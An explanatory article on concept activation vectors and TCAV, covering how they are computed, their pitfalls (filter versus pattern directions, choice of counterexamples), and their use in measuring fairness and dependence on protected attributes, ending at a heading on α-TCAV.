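# Concept activation vectors: measuring a neural network's sensitivity to human concepts, and removing neurons tied to protected attributes

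## Activations, concepts and protected attributes

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents a concept a person has defined with examples, such as "striped" or "female". Researchers use CAVs to measure how strongly a network's predictions depend on a concept, even one that is not among the network's training labels. *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), a preprint from Google Brain, introduced the method. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018), a revised version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, added a medical application. Both papers call the testing procedure TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors.

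Fairness was part of the motive from the start. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues noted that Inception, an image classifier, has an output class for "doctor" but no input that identifies "man" or "woman", so a method that only ranks inputs cannot measure gender bias. They wanted a method that people with little knowledge of machine learning could apply to an existing network without retraining it. Users should be able to define any concept after training and get a number that can be tested statistically. In *At I/O '19* (2019), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used the same example as a hypothetical case, saying that TCAV could reveal whether a model for detecting doctors treated being male as important because its training photos showed more male doctors.

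### Inside a network

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. If a layer has two neurons, each photo can be plotted as a point on graph paper, so a photo that produces activations of 3 and 1 becomes the point (3, 1). A layer of $m$ neurons gives a point in $m$ dimensions. Real layers are large. For example, if a layer's activations form a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position, flattening the grid into one list gives a point with 100,352 coordinates. Directions and angles in that space behave much as they do on paper.

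For each class, the final layer multiplies each activation in the layer before it by a weight and adds up the results, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The total is the class's logit, a raw score that a standard formula turns into a probability. If the only classes are "doctor" and "nurse", with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

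Suppose the two-neuron layer feeds a "doctor" logit equal to $2a_1 - a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations. The photo with activations (3, 1) then has a logit of 5. The gradient lists the rates at which the logit changes as each activation changes, here (2, −1). Raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, but in a deep network it differs from photo to photo and describes only the effect of small changes to each photo's activations.

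We can plot the activations for fifty photos of women and fifty of men as dots in two colours. A linear classifier is trained to separate the colours with its own weighted sum, $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + b$, which should be positive for one group and negative for the other. The points where the sum is zero form a straight line, which becomes a plane in three dimensions and a hyperplane in more than three. The weights $(w_1, w_2)$ define an arrow at right angles to this boundary, and a CAV is an arrow of this kind.

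A vector can capture a concept that no single neuron represents on its own. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks often represent a concept in a combination of neurons. If "female" lies along the vector (1, 1), for example, both neurons carry some of it and neither is "the gender neuron". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, sorts explanation methods by whether they tie a concept to one neuron or to a whole layer.

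Finding a boundary between the two groups does not show that the network uses the difference. Suppose the photos of women differ from those of men by a shift along the arrow (1, 2). The shift adds 1 to the first activation and 2 to the second, so the doctor logit changes by 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The layer encodes gender, but the prediction does not depend on it. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape can use the same two features with different weights, and shape is then irrelevant to sorting by colour. They warn that being able to predict race from a disease-detection network's features does not prove that the network uses race to detect disease.

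Researchers can test whether a neuron matters by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero, or to its average, and running the network again. Zeroing the first neuron for the photo at (3, 1) lowers the doctor logit from 5 to −1. Lee and colleagues describe an image generator that produced pictures with fewer trees after the units representing "tree" were removed. They also describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which researchers suppressed or doubled a neuron's activation and measured the change in the model's accuracy on facts.

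Ablation and the gradient can give different results. For example, if a logit rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 5 is zero, yet switching the neuron off lowers the logit by 2. A drawback of ablation is that it removes everything the neuron contributes, including effects unrelated to the concept under study.

### Why maps of pixels fall short

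Before CAVs, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) defines as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel. Such a map is poorly suited to showing whether a model uses gender, because no single pixel represents gender. If a classifier recognizes doctors, a bright patch over a face might reflect hair, make-up, skin or expression, or just the presence of a face. Kim and colleagues add that users can't choose which concepts a map picks up, and that brightness doesn't give them a quantity they can compare. For example, it is unclear what to conclude if the ears are brighter in one cat picture than in another.

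For some attributes, a saliency map may have no distinct region to highlight because the information is spread across most of the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which human experts generally cannot do. On X-rays from outside the training data, the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Covering the regions that saliency maps had marked lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image.

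People also read saliency maps badly. The slides for the 2018 conference talk *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, report an experiment with pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers that had captions added. A network could classify them by the picture or by the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and judged which had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident even when wrong.

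Some saliency maps hardly depend on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation did not change, however many layers they randomized. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave no real pattern to learn, and some of the resulting maps still looked plausible. Plain gradients passed both tests, which is mildly reassuring for TCAV because it also uses gradients. But passing shows only that a map responds to the model and the data, not that anyone can identify a concept from it.

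In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, again including Been Kim, studied methods that divide a model's output among its input features so that the shares add up. They proved that, for moderately rich classes of model, such methods can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves if they are also linear, meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both of this type. The researchers recommend first defining the question concretely, after which running the model many times on chosen inputs can do better.

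Fairness researchers still use saliency maps. *Attention IoU* (2025) notes that researchers frequently use attention maps, a close relative, to illustrate biases or to check attempts at removing them. Maps can help when the clue is in one part of the image. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes using saliency-based tools to detect a bias in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which wearing a necktie is closely correlated with gender. A map can highlight the necktie, but a person has to connect it to gender.

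### Protected attributes and two measures of fairness

Gender in these examples is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which a decision should not depend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, list race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. The necktie is a proxy, a different feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues call withholding the attribute from a model "fairness through unawareness" and judge it ineffective, because the model can usually predict the attribute from proxies. Photographs also have no separate gender field to withhold. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), gender in CelebA is spread across the image, and local features such as hair length, eyeshadow or lips each carry part of it.

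To say whether decisions are fair, researchers need a definition they can compute, and two come up constantly. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. With $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a favourable prediction and $A$ for the group, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{men}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{women}).$$

If a hiring model selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the parity gap is 20 percentage points. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% threshold.

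Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, brings in the true outcome $Y$, for instance whether an applicant is in fact qualified. It requires the true-positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the model selects) to be equal across groups, and likewise the false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom it selects):

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{men}, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{women}, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

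One condition can hold without the other. Suppose 60 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women are qualified. The table compares the hiring model with a policy that uses the model for men but selects 50 women by lottery, using the lottery's average results.

| Policy | Group | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
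| Model for everyone | Men | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Model for everyone | Women | 21 of 28 | 9 of 72 | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Lottery for women | Men | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Lottery for women | Women | 14 of 28 | 36 of 72 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly and still has the 20-point parity gap. The lottery closes that gap by treating qualified women worse. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, since it lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the percentages match. They also object that parity can rule out a perfect model. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would take 60 men and 28 women, a gap of 32 points. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds, but that criterion depends heavily on the record of who was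 qualified. If past prejudice shaped that record, a model with equal error rates will reproduce the prejudice.

### Measuring dependence and removing it

Anyone can compute both measures from a list of predictions, outcomes and group membership, without looking inside the model. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and proved that none of them can distinguish certain situations with different underlying causes. A 20-point gap might come from a network that relies on neckties, or from one that relies on exam results that happen to differ between the groups. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look inside the network, so the first question is whether they can measure how much a trained network depends on a concept such as gender.

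A good measurement does not establish whether removing the responsible parts makes the network's decisions fairer. Other neurons may carry the same information through proxies. The neurons researchers switch off may also help the network recognise qualified applicants. Removing them can also narrow the gap in selection rates while creating one in error rates, as the lottery did.

The 2017 preprint tested CAVs only for measurement. Kim and colleagues left bias reduction to future work, suggesting that adding a multiple of a CAV to a layer's activations might reduce a bias learned from the training data. Two years later, Pichai announced that Google had released TCAV's code "so everyone can make their AI systems fairer and more interpretable". Testing whether removing neurons tied to a protected attribute makes a system fairer requires comparing each group's selection and error rates before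 and after the removal, on data not used in training.

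## Computing a concept activation vector

To compute a CAV, an analyst runs examples of the concept and a set of counterexamples through the trained network, records the activations of one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept side. The analyst chooses the examples, the layer, and the type of classifier, and each choice can change the vector's direction.

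### Examples and activations

The concept set can be small and need not come from the network's training data. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues gathered 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. They note that curated photo sets already exist for fairness questions, such as those about gender. The counterexamples are usually random images. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), a Cambridge master's dissertation on making the method more reliable, Martin defined "striped" with 50 pictures from a public texture collection. The counterexamples were 50 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

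In an image classifier, the analyst flattens the layer's grid of activations into a vector with

$$m = \text{width} \times \text{height} \times \text{channels}$$

coordinates. The channels are the numbers at each grid position, and each responds to one kind of local feature. One of the last layers of Inception v3, the classifier in Martin's experiments, has an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 channels, which makes 131,072 coordinates. An early layer has 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600.

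These vectors have 131,072 dimensions, and Martin trained on only 67 pictures, 34 of the concept and 33 random. In that many dimensions, a hyperplane can split up to 131,073 points in any way, unless the points have a special arrangement. A classifier can therefore separate the training pictures perfectly whatever they show, so only its accuracy on new pictures is informative. Infinitely many hyperplanes can separate the training pictures, so the rule for picking one matters a lot.

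Flattening also ties a CAV to positions in the image. Suppose a layer has one stripe-detecting channel on a 2 by 2 grid, so that each picture gives four numbers. If every concept picture has its stripes in the top left corner, the CAV is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a picture with stripes only in the bottom right has a dot product of zero with it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a study of how CAVs can mislead, lists this spatial dependency as a property to check for, along with inconsistency between layers and entanglement with other concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) deals with position by averaging the CAV over the grid, which leaves one weight per channel.

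### Three ways to fit the vector

Let $a_i$ be the activation vector of picture $i$, and let $t_i$ be +1 for a concept example and −1 for a counterexample. A linear classifier gives each picture a score $s_i = w \cdot a_i + b$. The product $t_i s_i$ is positive when the picture is on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows with distance from the boundary.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels most likely. That is the same as minimizing

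$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i s_i}\right).$$

A support vector machine (SVM) minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - t_i s_i\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert,$$

where the analyst sets $\lambda$, the strength of a penalty on large weights. Implementations of logistic regression often add a similar penalty. In both cases the CAV is the weight vector divided by its length:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

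The third version needs no optimization. The analyst averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ is the average for the concept examples and $\mu_-$ the average for the counterexamples. For the boundary, Martin uses the hyperplane halfway between the two averages, which corresponds to $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_-\rVert^2)$.

Take a layer with three neurons. The concept examples have average activations of (1.8, 1.6, 0.5) and the other pictures have averages of (1.0, 1.0, 0.5). The difference is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its length is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, so it is already a unit vector and the difference-of-means CAV is

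$$v = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0).$$

The boundary is $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2 - 1.9 = 0$. A picture with activations (2, 1, 3) scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.9 = 0.3, so it falls on the concept side. Its unusually high third activation doesn't affect the score because the third neuron has the same average in both sets.

The three versions differ in how much each picture counts. The SVM's loss is 0 for a picture whose $t_i s_i$ is 3, and 0.8 for one at 0.2, close to the boundary. Moving the first picture slightly would not change the SVM, because only pictures near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine the result. The logistic losses for the same two pictures are about 0.05 and 0.60, so the first still counts a little. A difference of means gives every picture in a set the same weight.

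Martin checked this on "striped" by leaving out one of the 34 concept pictures at a time. The SVM vector changed when the omitted picture was one of the 20 support vectors and stayed exactly the same for the other 14. The difference-of-means vector changed with every omission, but most of the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the original. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

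The code released with TCAV was another source of variation. By default, it fitted an SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps on randomly ordered data and stops after a set number of passes. Martin found that the same pictures could produce surprisingly different CAVs depending on the random seed. The dissertation recommends the difference of means, and Elisha and colleagues cite its results as their reason for using that method instead of an SVM.

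The direction of the difference of means also changes little when some of the concept examples are wrong. Suppose a quarter of the concept pictures are random images. The average of the concept set then moves about a quarter of the way towards the average of the counterexamples, and in the three-neuron layer the difference becomes (0.6, 0.45, 0). Dividing this shorter vector by its length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) again, so the direction is the same. In practice, the average of a few stray pictures will not exactly match the average of the counterexamples. Still, when Martin added unrelated images to the striped set, the difference-of-means vectors stayed closest to their original direction among the four methods tested.

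### What the concept is compared with

A CAV describes a contrast, so its meaning depends on the counterexamples as much as on the concept examples. Suppose the analyst in the three-neuron example keeps the same concept pictures but switches to counterexamples that average (1.0, 1.6, 0.5). The difference is now (0.8, 0, 0) and the CAV is (1, 0, 0), so the second neuron no longer contributes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked how strongly CAVs can depend on it. *Explaining Explainability* also reports that the choice can substantially affect what a CAV means.

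Part of the problem is chance, since 50 random images are a small sample of all possible photographs. In one of Martin's tests, swapping one set of 50 random images for another changed the measured sensitivities much more than changing which concept pictures were used in training. Larger sets help. When Martin compared ten sets of 50 random images with ten sets of 500, the averages of the larger sets were consistently closer to the overall average. Random images are easy to collect, and a difference of means needs no correction when it compares 500 of them with 50 concept pictures.

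Using more random images makes the vector more stable, but it still contrasts the concept with a typical picture from the collection, which works poorly for gender. Suppose one neuron responds to faces and another to features that are more common in photos of women. Photos of women average (2, 1), photos of men average (2, 0), and random images, few of which show people, average (0, 0). Subtracting the random average from the women's average gives (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length 1. Most of this "female" vector represents faces, so a network whose output depended on faces but not on gender would appear to depend on being female.

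Kim and colleagues address this with the relative CAV, for which the analyst trains the classifier on one concept against another. Comparing women with men gives a difference of (0, 1), and the face neuron cancels out. With more than two concepts, the counterexamples for each are the examples of all the others, so the "striped" vector comes from striped pictures against a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have ordinary CAVs that are far from perpendicular, so comparing the concepts directly allows finer distinctions. They used relative CAVs in many of their experiments. Elisha and colleagues similarly take their counterexamples from image regions that show other concepts.

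A relative CAV can't detect what the two concepts have in common. If a logit rises for any photo of a person, regardless of gender, the female-against-male vector above shows no dependence. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector, so "more female" and "less male" are the same direction. The comparison cancels only the differences that the analyst has balanced between the sets. If the women in the photos are mostly indoors and the men mostly outdoors, the vector will also reflect the setting.

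Sorting other pictures by their cosine similarity to a CAV can show what the CAV represents. Kim and colleagues built a CAV from ImageNet pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to the suits or ties that executives wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties with a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They propose using this sorting to reveal biases in the example pictures used to build a CAV. This check is informal, though, and Martin warns that people easily see what they hope to find in the sorted pictures.

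### Where in the network a concept can be read

The analyst also has to choose a layer. The classifier's accuracy on pictures held back from training gives some guidance. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can pick out the concept. Kim and colleagues treat accuracy as a lower bound on how well the layer encodes the concept, because a layer could also encode it in a curved arrangement that no flat boundary can separate.

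In tests, classifiers for simple concepts such as colours were accurate throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, rose in the higher layers. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and colours, which later layers combine into objects.

Martin repeated the measurement in Inception v3 with four colours, four textures and four kinds of scene, training five classifiers per concept, each with different random counterexamples. Accuracy for textures was very high by the fifth of the eleven layers tested and stayed high. Accuracy for scenes such as roads started much lower and rose gradually. Average accuracy for colours rarely passed 90%, possibly because many random pictures also contain something green or red. As a control, Martin trained classifiers to separate one set of random images from another, but these learned nothing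 meaningful.

Given these results, the later layers are a natural place to look for gender or race. But a layer can encode gender without the prediction depending on it, as with the doctor logit, and high accuracy does not even show that the CAV points in the right direction.

### The direction that separates and the direction that changes

A vector can be excellent for detecting a concept and still misrepresent how the concept changes the activations. Take a layer with two neurons. Neuron A outputs the attribute (1 if the picture has it, 0 if not) plus some noise, which might be the picture's overall brightness. Neuron B outputs the same noise and nothing else. Here are four pictures:

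| Attribute | Noise | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron A alone is unreliable because it outputs 3 for one picture without the attribute and 2 for another with it. Subtracting B's output from A's removes the noise and recovers the attribute exactly. The best separating boundary therefore has a normal proportional to (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The weights on the two neurons are equal in size, although B on its own carries no information about the attribute.

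Pictures with the attribute average (3, 2) and the others average (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 0). On average, the attribute raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged. This difference vector is 45 degrees from the earlier vector.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the first kind of vector a filter and the second a pattern, following earlier work on brain imaging. Each comes from a regression, but the regressions run in opposite directions. A filter $h$ predicts the label from the activations, and a pattern $h$ predicts the activations from the label:

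$$\text{filter: } t \approx h \cdot a + b, \qquad \text{pattern: } a \approx t\,h + b.$$

In the second regression, $b$ is a vector with one entry per neuron. The solution for each entry is the covariance of that neuron's activation with the label, divided by the label's variance. When the label is 1 or 0, $b$ equals $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. So the difference of means, which Martin favoured for its stability, is also the pattern direction.

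The distinction matters because CAVs are mainly used to test how a prediction would change if a picture had more of the concept. Suppose a class's logit equals B's activation. Giving a picture the attribute then has no effect on the logit, but a step of length 1 along the filter vector lowers it by 0.71. An analyst using the filter vector would wrongly conclude that the attribute counts against the class.

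Pahde and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. In their two-neuron model, the concept shifts only the first neuron. Both neurons have independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and there is also shared noise of variance 1 along a line whose angle to the second neuron's axis is $\tau$. If the first neuron has a weight of 1, the weight on the second that leaves the least noise in the score is

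$$-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}.$$

This is zero only when the shared noise runs along one of the two axes, and is −0.83 at 45 degrees with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. They showed that logistic regression and SVMs tend to find such a tilted vector instead of the true direction (for SVMs, given enough data). Noise that is independent of the label does not tilt the pattern, because on average it is the same in both sets and cancels in the subtraction.

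A second cause of divergence is that some neurons have much larger activations than others. Suppose a concept shifts two neurons equally and the classifier gives them equal weights. If the first neuron's activations are multiplied by 1,000, the concept shifts the pair in proportion to (1000, 1). Logistic regression without a penalty divides that neuron's weight by 1,000 to keep the scores the same, so the weights become proportional to (0.001, 1). The two vectors are now almost at right angles. Bringing all neurons to a similar scale beforehand reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say that people computing CAVs commonly skip this step.

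### How the variants are related

There are several other ways to compute a CAV, and Schnoor and colleagues showed that some of them are nearly the same. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the pictures, instead of the average of the counterexamples, from the concept average. With equal numbers of concept pictures and counterexamples, this gives exactly half the difference of means. In the three-neuron example, the overall average is (1.4, 1.3, 0.5), so FastCAV is (0.4, 0.3, 0), which becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) when scaled to length 1. Unequal numbers change only the length, so FastCAV and the pattern CAV always point the same way and are equally accurate as classifiers.

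They also connected the pattern to ridge regression, a standard way to fit a filter. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error of the predicted labels plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Its solution multiplies the activations' covariance with the labels by an inverse matrix, which subtracts one neuron's noise from another's. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty dominates the matrix until it only shrinks every weight by the same factor. The solution is then proportional to the covariance, which is a multiple of the difference of means when the sets are of equal size.

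The four pictures in the table show the transition. Their noise has a variance of 1, and working through the ridge formula gives weights proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -1)$:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights, with A set to 1 | Angle to the pattern direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 27° |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 6° |
| 99 | (1, −0.01) | 0.6° |

So a setting that most users would leave at its default can determine whether a CAV is closer to a filter or to a pattern. Two analysts who both report "a ridge-regression CAV" computed from the same pictures may have vectors that point in quite different directions.

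Schnoor and colleagues treat a CAV as a random vector because it depends on which pictures are sampled. When the CAV is computed as a difference of means, its expected value is the difference between the true means of the two populations, and it varies less around that value as the analyst adds pictures. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* proposes a method for finding two directions together, without labelled examples: the one along which a vision network encodes a concept in its activations and the one it uses to decode that concept.

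### Measuring the divergence in real networks

To find out how much this matters outside toy examples, Pahde and colleagues needed to know the true direction of a concept, so they used concepts that they could add to a picture or remove at will. They worked with three sets of images:

- 25,331 photos of skin lesions, where they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures
- 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, where they brightened 20% of the pictures in one of five age groups
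- 6,000 computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape

After training networks on these images, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. Subtracting the activations of one image from those of the other gave a true concept direction for each pair. They then averaged the cosine similarity between these directions and each CAV.

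In VGG16, a standard image classifier, the pattern CAV was significantly closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV in all 13 convolutional layers and for all three sets of images. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as the theory predicts. Six other convolutional networks showed the same trend. Rescaling the neurons brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern CAV was still closer.

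Classification accuracy did not reveal that the filter CAVs pointed in the wrong direction. On the bird images, most of them classified more than 90% of unseen pictures correctly.

Further tests pointed to the causes identified in the two-neuron model. The filters deviated most from the true direction on the neurons whose activations varied most, but the patterns did not. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, the researchers put the concept in one dimension and added rotated noise and 100 unrelated signals. The pattern CAV stayed close to the true direction, while the rotated noise shifted the SVM's vector away from it. In the timestamp experiment, mislabelled pictures quickly degraded the filters but had little effect on the pattern. An unsupervised method, which searches for directions without labels, found one closer to the timestamp's true direction than the SVM's vector, though not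 as close as the pattern.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards pattern CAVs. Pahde and colleagues define the true direction as a difference in activations with and without the concept, and a pattern CAV is a difference in average activations with and without the concept, so the two should agree fairly well. The definition is still reasonable for measuring sensitivity, which is about the effect of adding the concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for sensitivity tests and for correcting a model that relies on an unwanted concept, but they say a filter may be better for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture.

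Fairness work is harder because an analyst can't add gender to a photo the way one can add a timestamp. The proof that noise cancels out of the pattern assumes that the noise is independent of the concept, but hair length, clothing and setting are correlated with gender. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research. Suppose 40% of the men and 2% of the women in a photo collection wear neckties, and one neuron outputs 1 for a necktie and 0 otherwise. The female-minus-male difference in that neuron's average output is −0.38, and collecting more photos of the same kind won't remove it. The analyst has to choose photos in which equal shares of the women and men wear neckties, and do the same for every other proxy that should stay out of the vector.

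## From the vector to a sensitivity score

A CAV gives the direction of a concept in a layer, but a network can encode a concept without using it. To measure whether the network uses it, Kim and colleagues move a picture's activations a tiny distance along the CAV and calculate how fast a class's logit changes. They call this rate the conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept. Each picture has its own value, and the TCAV score combines the values for all pictures in a class into one number.

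### The slope along a concept

Written as a limit, the conceptual sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon}.$$

- $x$ is the input, such as a photo, and $k$ is the class, such as "doctor".
- $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations that $x$ produces in layer $l$.
- $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$.
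- $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$ in layer $l$, with length 1.
- $\epsilon$ is the length of the step.

The numerator is the logit after the step minus the logit before it, and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the change per unit of distance. In practice nobody has to take the step. Moving by $\epsilon$ along the CAV changes the activation of neuron $j$ by $\epsilon v_j$, and that changes the logit by about $\epsilon v_j$ times the slope for that neuron. Adding this up over all neurons and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the dot product of the gradient and the CAV:

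$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l = \sum_j \frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial a_j}\, v_j.$$

The gradient does not depend on the concept, so testing ten concepts on one picture takes one gradient and ten dot products.

A simple saliency map uses the gradient $\partial h_k(x) / \partial x_{a,b}$ for the pixel at each position $(a, b)$, which gives 40,000 numbers for a grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels. Conceptual sensitivity is a single number for each picture and concept.

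Take the three-neuron layer again, with its CAV of (0.8, 0.6, 0), and suppose the rest of the network computes the logit

$$h = -a_1 + 2\max(0,\ a_2 - 1) + 3a_3.$$

The middle term is zero until $a_2$ reaches 1 and rises steadily after that. Bends like this are common in neural networks. The gradient is (−1, 2, 3) when $a_2$ is above 1 and (−1, 0, 3) when it is below, so the sensitivity is

$$a_2 > 1:\quad -0.8 + 1.2 + 0 = +0.4, \qquad\qquad a_2 < 1:\quad -0.8 + 0 + 0 = -0.8.$$

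Taking a small step along the CAV confirms the first value. A picture with activations (2, 1.5, 0.5) has a logit of 0.5. Moving the activations 0.1 along the CAV gives (2.08, 1.56, 0.5) and a logit of 0.54, a rise of 0.04, or 0.4 per unit. The third neuron has the largest weight in the logit but adds nothing to the sensitivity, because the CAV's third component is zero.

### Counting signs

The same concept can therefore raise the logit for one picture and lower it for another. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as the share of its inputs with positive sensitivity:

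$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs labelled $k$ and the bars count its members. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, read a score near 1 as a push towards the class, a score near 0 as a strong negative effect, and a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect. There is an odd exception at exactly zero. As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*, a sensitivity of zero is not positive, so a class that ignores the concept completely would score 0, the same as a class for which the concept always counts against. With a real CAV, small errors usually tip the sensitivity one way or the other, and Pahde and colleagues treat 0.5 as the expected score for a network that is insensitive to the concept.

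Suppose the class has ten pictures and $a_2$ is above 1 in six of them. The TCAV score is 0.6, which suggests that the concept slightly favours the class. The mean sensitivity is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.4 - 4 \times 0.8}{10} = -0.08,$$

which suggests the opposite. The score measures how often a small step raises the logit, and the mean measures how much the logit changes on average. If the concept were "female" and the class "hire", an analyst who looked only at the score would miss that the losses for four applicants outweigh the gains for the other six.

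The score counts the signs of the derivatives because their sizes are hard to interpret. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* that nobody knows the scale of the derivatives in advance. For example, if we multiply a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network makes the same predictions, but every sensitivity at that layer falls to a tenth of its earlier value, with its sign unchanged. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a metric that accounts for size. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how concepts affect language models, uses the raw sensitivity. It applies the tanh function to bring the value between −1 and 1, because it compares the result with differences between probabilities.

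Ignoring the size of the sensitivities can make an unused concept look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in noisy images where the bars were red or green. Colour was independent of orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly, but its layers still encoded colour. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but in two of the three layers their signs were consistent enough to pass TCAV's significance test. Across the study's synthetic tests, the scores for irrelevant concepts were typically close to 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

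### α-TCAV: replacing the yes-or-no count

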